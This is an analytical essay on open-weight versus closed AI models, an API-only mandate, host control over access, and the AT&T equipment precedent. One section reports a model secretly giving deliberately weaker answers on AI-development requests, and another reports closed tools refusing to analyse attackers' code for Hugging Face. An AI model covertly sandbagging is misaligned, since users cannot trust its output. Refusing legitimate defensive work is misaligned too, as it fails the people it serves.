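The committees used three companies as case studies, questioning them through document requests, briefings and written answers. Uren reports that all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility.

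Airbnb's customised version of Qwen powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash told the House committees that it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, Yeni Şafak reported. DoorDash treats the models' output as untrusted and verifies the model files before using them.

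According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Their usage adds nothing to Alibaba's revenue, and little of it would show up on OpenRouter. Yet an American company selling model access has lost the work or had to compete for it against a product with no licence fee.

Anysphere had a different reason, because it sells a model of its own. It said that Composer 2, the coding model it built on Kimi K2.5, performed comparably to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, its competitors in coding tools, at a fraction of the cost. By November its plans had changed, and it told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so besides the political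 reason to leave, Anysphere now has an in-house supplier, which an independent start-up would lack.

The price of hosted models can also threaten a start-up's survival. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reported that model costs had cut the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. Harvey was then spending about $1.50 to deliver its service for every dollar customers paid. Its margin became positive again after it built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is one company over a few months, but it shows the adaptation channel at work. Harvey kept its customers and replaced its supplier, which it could do quickly because Moonshot had published the weights.

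Zhao described a pattern that would make such cases common. A company launches a product on an expensive model to reduce technical risk. Once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users, the monthly bill can reach $10,000 to $100,000, and adapting a cheaper model becomes worth the cost. Fireworks sells that service, but its sales suggest that he is right about some customers. In July it reported annualized revenue of more than $1 billion.

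The committees recognised the competitive motive too. Their July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, lists "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models. But the three cases can't show how common these reasons are, because the committees investigated companies that already used Chinese models and described the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". A company answering hostile lawmakers also has reason to emphasise cost and performance.

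Counts of modified models cover far more users but give much less information about each. Developers had published over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as cited by longform.social. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the site in November and December 2025 came from Chinese developers. The derivative count gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model serving millions of people, and it misses derivatives that companies keep private, such as Airbnb's and Anysphere's. It is good evidence that people use the freedom to modify weights, but poor evidence of how much business depends on that freedom.

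The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance customers want. They proposed a national programme to build one and urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk critical infrastructure. The order would matter for competition, because if the ban came first, contractors would have to choose between the leaders' hosted models and whatever American open models existed at the time.

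American open-weight models have been improving. In July, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, made its debut with an open-weight model, and Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. A month later, Uren still judged the American models worse than the Chinese ones.

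### How far behind open models are

Open models, customers' free alternative, trail closed models in capability by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Mozilla also reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

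Nagle and Yue found a shorter lag on GPQA. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, which combine many tests. Followers also catch up on any single test as the leaders approach its maximum score. All such figures date quickly, because each new flagship widens the gap until the next open model narrows it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships in November, after the September figures.

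Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, so a customer who wants the best current coding model has no open substitute, while one who sorts documents or answers routine enquiries may have had one for a year. Competitive pressure from open weights is therefore strongest on routine work and weakest on the newest capabilities, where the leading developers charge most.

If open releases stopped completely, this would change gradually. The gap between the weights already online and the frontier would grow from four months to about sixteen after a year. Companies like Harvey, which need a model good enough for demanding professional work, would lose their open alternative well before companies with simpler needs.

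### Computing power, data and distribution

The leading developers have kept most of the revenue even though anyone has been able to download capable models for several years, so withholding weights may not be the main reason they stay ahead. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have argued that computing power, data and distribution concentrate the market whether or not developers publish weights.

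There is good evidence that computing power is important. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, while the two developers spent heavily on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies gain from both the rising value of their stakes and the developers' bills. A newcomer without such a backer must find the money for a large training run some other way. Publishing an older model's weights saves the newcomer some of that training, but doesn't give it the chips to train the next model.

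Distribution matters in the same way. Anthropic's IPO filing showed that 48% of its revenue came through cloud partners, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. Companies that already rent servers from Amazon or Google can add Claude to the same account. Meta now has a hosted frontier model, Muse Wonder, but no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). If Meta struggles to turn an excellent model into revenue, a small open developer is unlikely to succeed.

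The argument about data is harder to assess. Hosts learn from the requests they receive, as far as their contracts allow, while a company running its own copy of a model keeps that data private. *Two Loops* argues that data from wide use can also build up around open models, because Chinese factories and robot makers that deploy them collect specialised records that American developers can't easily obtain. If so, publishing weights may move the data advantage from model developers to the businesses that use the models.

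In March 2026, Grogan himself argued that open models had already turned the underlying technology into a commodity, and that companies selling applications would displace the model developers. By October, Anthropic was reporting growth of 1,400% and an 85% margin. The margin presumably excludes the cost of research and training, since operating profit in the second quarter was only $1 billion. Neither figure looks like that of a commodity business, although Patience reported that Anthropic's growth had begun to slow.

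The need for computing power limits how much open weights can increase competition, but it does much less to justify an API-only mandate. Shortages of chips and money would concentrate the market with or without the mandate, which would add a separate barrier for companies that adapt someone else's model. Renting enough servers to run a model costs far less than training one, which is why sixteen companies could sell access to DeepSeek-V3.

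### Whether cheap alternatives hold prices down

Open models may have a large effect even if their revenue share is small. Patience writes that "they don't need to win market share to set the price". In the invented price example, the rival's open model held down the leader's price without winning any customers. The 4% share that Nagle and Yue measured is therefore consistent with either strong pressure on the leaders or almost none, and we can tell which only from price changes.

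Nagle and Yue's data give some reason to doubt that open models push leading developers to cut prices. Prices within each family of models hardly moved over the five months, although OpenAI published open weights in August. Many customers also kept paying for closed models when a better and cheaper open one was available. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding problems and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more usage. In most of their regressions, an open model had 63% to 88% less usage than a closed one with the same price and scores, though the estimate lost statistical significance in some versions. A leader has little need to cut its price for customers who won't leave. Nagle and Yue can't tell whether these customers stayed because of switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of Chinese models.

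The 2026 token counts and Harvey's switch suggest that those customers have since become more willing to leave. A price cut by Anthropic fits that explanation. On 9 November it launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below its predecessor. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open may have prompted Anthropic's cut, but competition with OpenAI and Google or lower running costs would also explain it. OpenAI's matching prices suggest that the leaders watch each other at least as closely as they watch open developers.

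Nagle and Yue also come close to estimating the direct cost of a mandate. They estimate how much more users of open models would spend if those models didn't exist and they had to switch to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. Spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year when scaled up to the whole market. The increase is small because open models had few users and because the leaders also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

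This is the best number available to supporters of a mandate, but it depends on closed models' prices staying the same. Nagle and Yue estimate that the whole market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, with almost all of it spent on closed models. If closed developers could charge just 10% more without open competitors, customers would pay over $3 billion extra, nearly three times the top of the range. The range is also based on usage in 2025, before open models' share of tokens grew, and excludes fine-tuned models like Airbnb's and Harvey's.

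Their headline figure of $24.8 billion is what customers would have saved in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were both better and cheaper. An API-only mandate wouldn't cost customers that sum, because they weren't making those savings. But it would remove the chance to make them later, which is worth a good deal if customers are slowly learning to switch.

### What a rule nobody has tried would change

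Every figure here comes from a market in which developers may publish weights, so there is no comparison group of customers under a mandate. Economists could learn something by comparing how closed-model prices change around a major open release for work the new model does well and work it does badly. But releases come close together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all launched models between 9 and 18 November, and any of those launches could have caused a price change in that period. Published prices also omit the private discounts through which large customers would benefit first.

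Even a clean result of this kind would measure only the effect of releasing an open model. A mandate would prevent later releases, and developers would change their plans before it took effect. Much of its effect would also depend on whether its threshold covered models like the one Harvey built on.

Chinese export controls may provide a closer test. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has proposed export controls that could stop new releases. If the ministries began to refuse export licences, American hosts would lose their supply of new Chinese models while American law stayed the same. Any rise in the leading developers' prices for routine work would then be informative about the effect of losing that supply. The result would be much harder to interpret if Washington restricted Chinese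 models at the same time, because customers would also be giving up the models they already used.

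## How hosts have used their control over access

Hosts can already turn a customer away, limit what the customer may do with a model, or withdraw the model altogether. Price data don't capture the effects of these actions, and an API-only mandate would leave more customers without an alternative to the hosts. Five decisions from 2026 show how hosts and governments use this control while customers can still turn to open weights.

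| Decision | Who made it | Who went without | For how long | Closest substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers from Claude Fable 5 on building advanced AI | Anthropic | People working on the largest AI models | Hidden limits for about two days in June, then visible ones | Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, other hosts' models |
| Notice to end Cursor's supply of models | OpenAI | Cursor's customers, who lost only new models | 28 August to 2 December | The customer's own OpenAI account, other models in Cursor |
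| Order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | All customers | 12 June to about 1 July for Fable 5 | Other hosts, open models such as GLM-5.2 |
| Mythos 5 for vetted partners only | Anthropic | Everyone outside the programme | Since its launch in June | Fable 5, without its strongest cyber skills |
| Retirement of GPT-5 and o3 from the API | OpenAI | Every business still using them | Permanently, from 11 December | Newer OpenAI models |

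### Terms against building competitors

One restriction applies to every business customer from the start. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. The full clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, also forbids helping anyone else do so. OpenAI enforces a similar rule, and its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes the terms of Elon Musk's xAI as much like OpenAI's own.

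A ban on training rival models protects a developer's investment from distillation, but Anthropic's "competing product" clause covers far more. Read literally, it could cover Cursor, a coding tool that runs partly on Claude and competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Anthropic supplies Cursor anyway. In practice, the clause lets Anthropic choose which competitors to serve.

Anthropic has restricted some companies' access to its models, if the unsigned web page *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025* is accurate. In June 2025 it cut off most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice, and Windsurf had to ask customers to connect their own Anthropic accounts. That August it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, citing its terms on competing use.

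A start-up that can't train on Claude's answers can still build on Kimi or Qwen within their licences. Under an API-only mandate, every new model above the threshold would be available only on its host's terms. If all the hosts kept clauses like Anthropic's, no newcomer could lawfully train on the outputs of any leading model released after the mandate began.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

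A contract term deters only people who expect to be caught. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, to enforce some of its rules automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, lists the topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and the development of advanced AI models. The last covers work such as setting up the software for a large training run or designing AI chips.

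When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice and got an answer from an older model. When a request was about developing advanced AI, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without notifying the user. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, in which Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that these changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

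Those small percentages don't show that the competitive effect was small, because few organisations train the largest models. If a restricted organisation used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would have affected at least 30% of its requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers are probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share. Only Anthropic has the data to calculate the actual share.

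Anthropic said its reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but that classifiers would also stop the people most willing to ignore those terms.

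*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, soon to join OpenAI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the same research. He argued that if the aim were to slow AI development, the company with the top model should be the one to abstain.

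Howard's argument is the most damaging to Anthropic's stated reason. The system card includes examples of Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, in their own research. Anthropic could answer that its safeguards are better than other developers', but outsiders can't easily verify a company's judgement of its rivals. The card also uses the heading "competitive use safeguards" for the original limits. The name may refer only to the contract's ban on competing use, but it shows how closely the safety measure and the commercial one overlapped.

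Within two days, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy so that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and the user would see a notice each time. In a message that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards can also target requests more narrowly and so block fewer harmless ones, and it warned that the visible version might produce more false alarms.

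The change made the restriction visible to users but did not remove it. Under the hidden version, a researcher who got a poor answer about training software couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened it. A developer who sees the notice can take the work to another host. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing advanced models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were competitive.

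Mowshowitz's view is reasonable as long as customers have alternatives, since companies rarely have to help their rivals. It would be harder to defend under an API-only mandate, especially if the other hosts adopted the same limits.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. Existing models kept working in the meantime, but OpenAI said it would not supply new ones, so Cursor's customers would not get the forthcoming Astra through Cursor's contract.

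OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing the conduct of two companies SpaceX now owns. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The xAI violation was distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

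Musk's admission, which is on the court record, gives OpenAI's stated reason some support that outsiders can check. They can't check how much that reason influenced OpenAI, which also had commercial reasons to act. Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX's Grok models compete with GPT. OpenAI had also just defeated a lawsuit in which Musk sought $150 billion.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) described three options for customers. They could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and pay the standard price, though this would not work for autocomplete, background agents or several other features. They could install OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor, or switch to another company's model. Customers who chose either of the first two options would still pay OpenAI, and the Codex extension would also replace part of what Cursor sells.

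OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline instead of cutting Cursor off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). On 2 December, days after SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Grok Build now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement added stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by both teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

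The new protections may have met OpenAI's concern about distillation, the threat of a cut-off may have gotten it a better price, or both. The public can't tell without seeing the agreement, and a competition authority would have to demand a copy to find out.

Cursor was also unusually well placed to resist. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the tool's use, which Tom's Guide reported as a share of model traffic and Engadget as a share of customers. Anthropic, a rival host, had an interest in keeping Cursor supplied, and its co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own coding model, built on Kimi's published weights. An API-only mandate would leave Cursor's low reliance on OpenAI and its support from Anthropic in place, but would make it harder to build a successor to that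 model.

### The June shutdown

A government can also act through a host. On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department issued an export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reported that the order cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in this case those against cyberattacks.

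Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing, according to The Next Web, that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights make the same argument about marginal risk, but The Next Web noted that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, not to publish the weights. About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

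Outsiders had little way to judge the government's reason. Anthropic had written in the system card that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested them. A jailbreak could still have existed, and the government would have had good reason to keep the details secret, but that secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell if the order was a mistake.

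Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks. It returned around 1 July, according to the investor Tunguz, who says that Anthropic then processed requests only in the United States and charged 10% more for them. Tunguz also wrote that the shutdown applied only outside the United States, but The Next Web and Graylin and Rosenwasser say it was worldwide.

Other suppliers moved quickly to attract worried customers. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as evidence that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the next day, and Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the order. But Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order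 can have affected only its timing and marketing.

The shutdown suggests that control over access does not always strengthen the leading companies. An incumbent lost sales because it was a host, since the government only had to contact one company, which could comply within hours. Nobody could have shut off copies of GLM-5.2 already on customers' machines. Under a mandate, incumbents would face more of this risk, but their customers would have fewer alternatives while a model was off. They would mostly turn to other incumbents, unless another government was giving the orders.

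### Who may use the strongest cyber models

Anthropic offers the same model weights as two products. Fable 5 is for the public, and its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and goes only to members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic describes as vetted partners that defend critical software infrastructure. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, so members get a much stronger cybersecurity tool than the public does.

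A developer can't divide its customers this way once it has published the weights. This is the clearest case of a host's control serving safety, because some people would use a model that can write cyberattacks to do harm, while others would use it for legitimate work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber capabilities and its safeguards, which provides outside evidence for the restriction.

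Outsiders can't check the choice of members as easily. Anthropic wants organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but many security companies could fairly claim to do that. A company that gets in can find flaws in its clients' software that a competitor outside the programme would miss, so membership has commercial value. Anthropic has an obvious safety reason to keep the list short, and it could favour good customers when choosing members without anyone noticing. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

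Tunguz wrote that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, then offered it through a public API. By the autumn, GPT-5.6 was a popular model in ChatGPT.

Restrictions also affect defenders who aren't members of any programme. After attackers broke into Hugging Face in July, closed American tools refused to analyse the attackers' code, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance has an interest in this story, because it treats the incident as the reason for its founding. The incident still shows a safety filter blocking a legitimate user in an emergency. Hugging Face could use an open-weight model straight away, while applying to a restricted programme might have taken too long.

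### When a host retires a model

Most withdrawals are unrelated to rivals or danger. On 11 December OpenAI will remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API, after its usual six months' notice. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI will not redirect requests to a newer model, so software that still requests an old model will get an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day.

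The cost of moving depends on which replacement is good enough. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million back pays $450 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost it $1,500, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $150. The company also has to test whichever it picks, and perhaps repeat its fine-tuning. Airbnb, by contrast, can run its customised Qwen for as long as it keeps the files and the machines.

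When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, it said that removing older models freed computing power for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). That is a plausible business reason, and many customers will be better off with the new models. But OpenAI still decides when customers must move, and some users, including one who does cybersecurity research, said no newer model was as good for their work.

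### Open weights with conditions

Developers of open-weight models also set conditions on access. Z.ai published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 26 August under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two days later it released the full GLM-5.3 under its own licence. A company that sells access to the model and has had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially.

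These details come from a post by Tunguz that also makes the false claim that OpenAI cut Cursor off on 12 November. However, the House committees found that newer Chinese licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, which supports the general picture.

Z.ai's stated reason is weaker than Anthropic's reason for Glasswing. The review applies to the largest cloud companies, which probably have better security than most, and exempts small hosts. It also does nothing about a malicious user who downloads the files. Z.ai runs the review and decides who passes. A commercial motive explains the threshold better. Tunguz compares such terms to products that are free until the customer grows large enough to pay.

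The condition could weaken the price competition that makes open models cheap, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the sort of companies it would cover. But Z.ai has much less power than a host. A company running GLM-5.3 for its own use needs no review, and Fireworks AI, whose reported revenue is well below the threshold, could sell access without one. If a large cloud company skipped the review, Z.ai would have to take it to court, whereas OpenAI can stop answering a customer's requests. Z.ai's new terms don't affect GLM-5.2, which it already released under the MIT licence.

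Users of open weights can therefore also depend on the developer, mainly for the next version. If more developers copied Z.ai, the supply of open weights could tighten further, and an API-only mandate would then remove less freedom than it would today.

### What case reports leave out

These are only the cases that reached the press, which favours disputes between famous companies. Cursor has at least thousands of customers, and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI was already news. A start-up that loses its account may say nothing because it hopes to get the account back or doesn't want to alarm investors. Reports can also be exaggerated, since journalists cover an announced cut-off more widely than a quiet extension, as Tunguz's mistake about Cursor suggests.

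Nobody outside the hosts knows how often they refuse or close accounts, or how many customers they serve without trouble. The only figure resembling a rate in these cases is Anthropic's 0.03%, an estimate for a policy that lasted two days. The extent of the harm is also unclear. The letter from security leaders shows that the June shutdown hurt defenders, but not how many attacks they missed or how much they spent on replacements.

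Customers in all these cases could also have moved at least some of their work to an open-weight model. This may partly explain why Anthropic retreated so quickly and OpenAI kept extending Cursor's access, though bad publicity and competition from other hosts would also explain both. If the risk of losing customers to open-weight models did restrain the hosts, they would restrict access more under an API-only mandate than they did in 2026. A regulator could begin to test this by collecting the hosts' records of refusals and closures, including the reason they gave each customer.

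## What happened to competition under safety rules in other industries

For decades AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, let customers connect only equipment that it supplied. AT&T said this protected the network, but it also shut out other manufacturers. The rule is the closest precedent for an API-only mandate because it forbade a way of supplying a product. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the 1962 American drug law mainly added to companies' costs, and economists have measured how each affected companies of different sizes.

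### AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment

The ban was a clause in AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The clause barred customers from attaching anything "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T claimed the right to cut off anyone who did.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. In December 1948 the company complained to the FCC that AT&T was telling sellers and users that telephone tariffs prohibited the device. The FCC rejected the complaint almost seven years later. It found that the device did no physical damage to AT&T's facilities, but objected that speakers who sealed the cup against their faces sounded quieter and somewhat distorted to the listener.

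The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The distortion affected only the two people on the call, and AT&T accepted that a customer could get much the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. In a footnote, the court called the arrangement "inherently unfair" because AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

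The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's revised tariff still barred equipment that linked the network to another communications system. This included the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter's company in Dallas had sold about 3,500 Carterfones by 1966. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court asked the FCC to decide whether the tariff was lawful.

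In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices to its network had been unlawful from the start because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The commissioners found no adequate evidence that harmless devices had to be banned. They said AT&T could still make improvements by revising its technical standards, and owners would then have to adapt their devices or stop using them.

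Between 1955 and 1968, the main change was how much proof of harm the FCC wanted. It had readily accepted weak arguments in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the economic historian Peter Temin. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau in the 1960s, required AT&T to explain exactly how a device would damage the network before the agency would prohibit it.

### What the National Academy of Sciences found

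The Carterfone was harmless, but telephones, switchboards and computer terminals in general might not be. The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, to examine the question. Its fifteen-member panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Telephone Laboratories and engineers from Xerox and the computer maker Univac, so both sides of the dispute were represented.

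The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled attachment of equipment to the telephone network was dangerous. It could put lethal voltages on lines that repair crews handled with bare hands. Signals that were too strong could spill into other people's calls, and customers sending data had a reason to turn up the power because it reduced errors on their own lines. Poorly made dials could send wrong numbers through the system. The report also judged AT&T's limits on signal strength technically sound.

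But the panel found two acceptable ways to prevent the harm. AT&T could keep supplying a protective device between the customer's equipment and the line, or an independent programme could test and certify the equipment and the people who installed and maintained it. The panel rejected letting manufacturers certify themselves because it thought substandard products would inevitably reach the market. It also refused to exempt any class of user, however expert.

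Certification would have checked only whether equipment could harm the network or its workers, so AT&T could not have used poor quality as an easy ground for excluding a competitor's telephone. The panel thought certification would probably increase innovation overall but admitted that it had little data. The National Academy of Sciences left the decision between the two methods to others because the choice depended on economics and the structure of the industry.

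### Connecting devices and registration

AT&T kept control of connections to its network through its tariffs. From January 1969, these let customers attach other companies' equipment only through a connecting device that the telephone company supplied. Dials and other parts that sent control signals also had to come from the telephone company. In 1969 the FCC recorded several parties' objections that this defied the Carterfone ruling, but it let the tariffs take effect.

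These devices made switching less attractive because a customer who bought a competitor's telephone also had to pay for AT&T's device, which an AT&T telephone didn't need. The Academy's panel found that some devices were more protective than necessary, and that some were complicated, worked only marginally and could degrade performance. There were nearly 100 kinds by 1974, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*.

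The national association of state regulators and seventeen state commissions examined 1,523 cases of problems, using data from AT&T, and concluded in April 1973 that customers' equipment had harmed the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and reported no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC's comparison was the relevant one, because faults in competitors' equipment don't show that it is worse if AT&T's equipment fails just as often.

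Under a registration programme the FCC adopted in 1975, manufacturers could register models that met published technical criteria, and customers could then plug them straight into the telephone network. Customers could still attach unregistered equipment through a connecting device. AT&T had to register its own models too, although its older equipment was largely exempt. The commission reasoned that if only some competitors faced the rules, others could use the procedures against them.

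AT&T, other telephone companies and state regulators challenged the FCC's programme in court and lost. The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) describes the economic arguments on both sides. AT&T's Bell System first estimated its compliance costs at $350 million. After the FCC simplified the programme, Bell lowered the estimate to $94 million for the first year, and the judges noted that even this figure came without a breakdown. One independent manufacturer expected to spend up to $500,000 redesigning its products.

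Judge Widener dissented because he thought household customers would bear the cost. Telephone companies charged businesses high prices for equipment and used the money to keep home service cheap. The state regulators' association estimated that letting customers attach their own equipment more freely would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. Dean Ball's argument that high margins on AI models pay for the next generation likewise defends a protected profit by what it funds. The majority answered that states could subsidise households in other ways, for example by charging businesses more for their lines.

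The majority also pointed out that telephone companies couldn't show they had lost equipment sales since 1969. Widener replied that this was no surprise, because few customers would buy a telephone and then rent a device to use it. His explanation is convincing, so sales in those years are poor evidence of what open competition would have done, since the rule allowed rival equipment but discouraged customers from buying it.

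| Period | Rule for other companies' equipment | Who bore the cost of protection | Position of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Forbidden | Customers and makers of the banned equipment | Shut out, apart from a few tolerated or disputed products |
| 1969 to 1977 | Allowed through the telephone company's device | Only customers who used competitors' equipment | Able to sell, at a disadvantage |
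| After 1977 | Allowed directly once the model is registered | All manufacturers, including AT&T | Able to sell on similar terms |

### How much competition followed

Registration opened the market for telephone equipment, but AT&T kept a large share of it for years. Before the programme, according to the FCC (2000), telephone companies had monopoly control of the equipment that customers used. GAO (1981) reported that the FCC's decisions had let competition into the manufacture of this equipment. Horning, Lawton and Racster (1988) suggested that the market for office switchboards and other customer equipment may by then have been one in which many firms sold somewhat different products and each had a little control over its price.

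AT&T was still the dominant supplier of customer equipment when a court-approved settlement broke up the company on 1 January 1984, and it kept $4 billion of that equipment, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T Introduces CBXs and LANs*. The exception was computerised office switchboards, where competitors had been taking large shares since the late 1970s and AT&T didn't introduce its own model until 1983.

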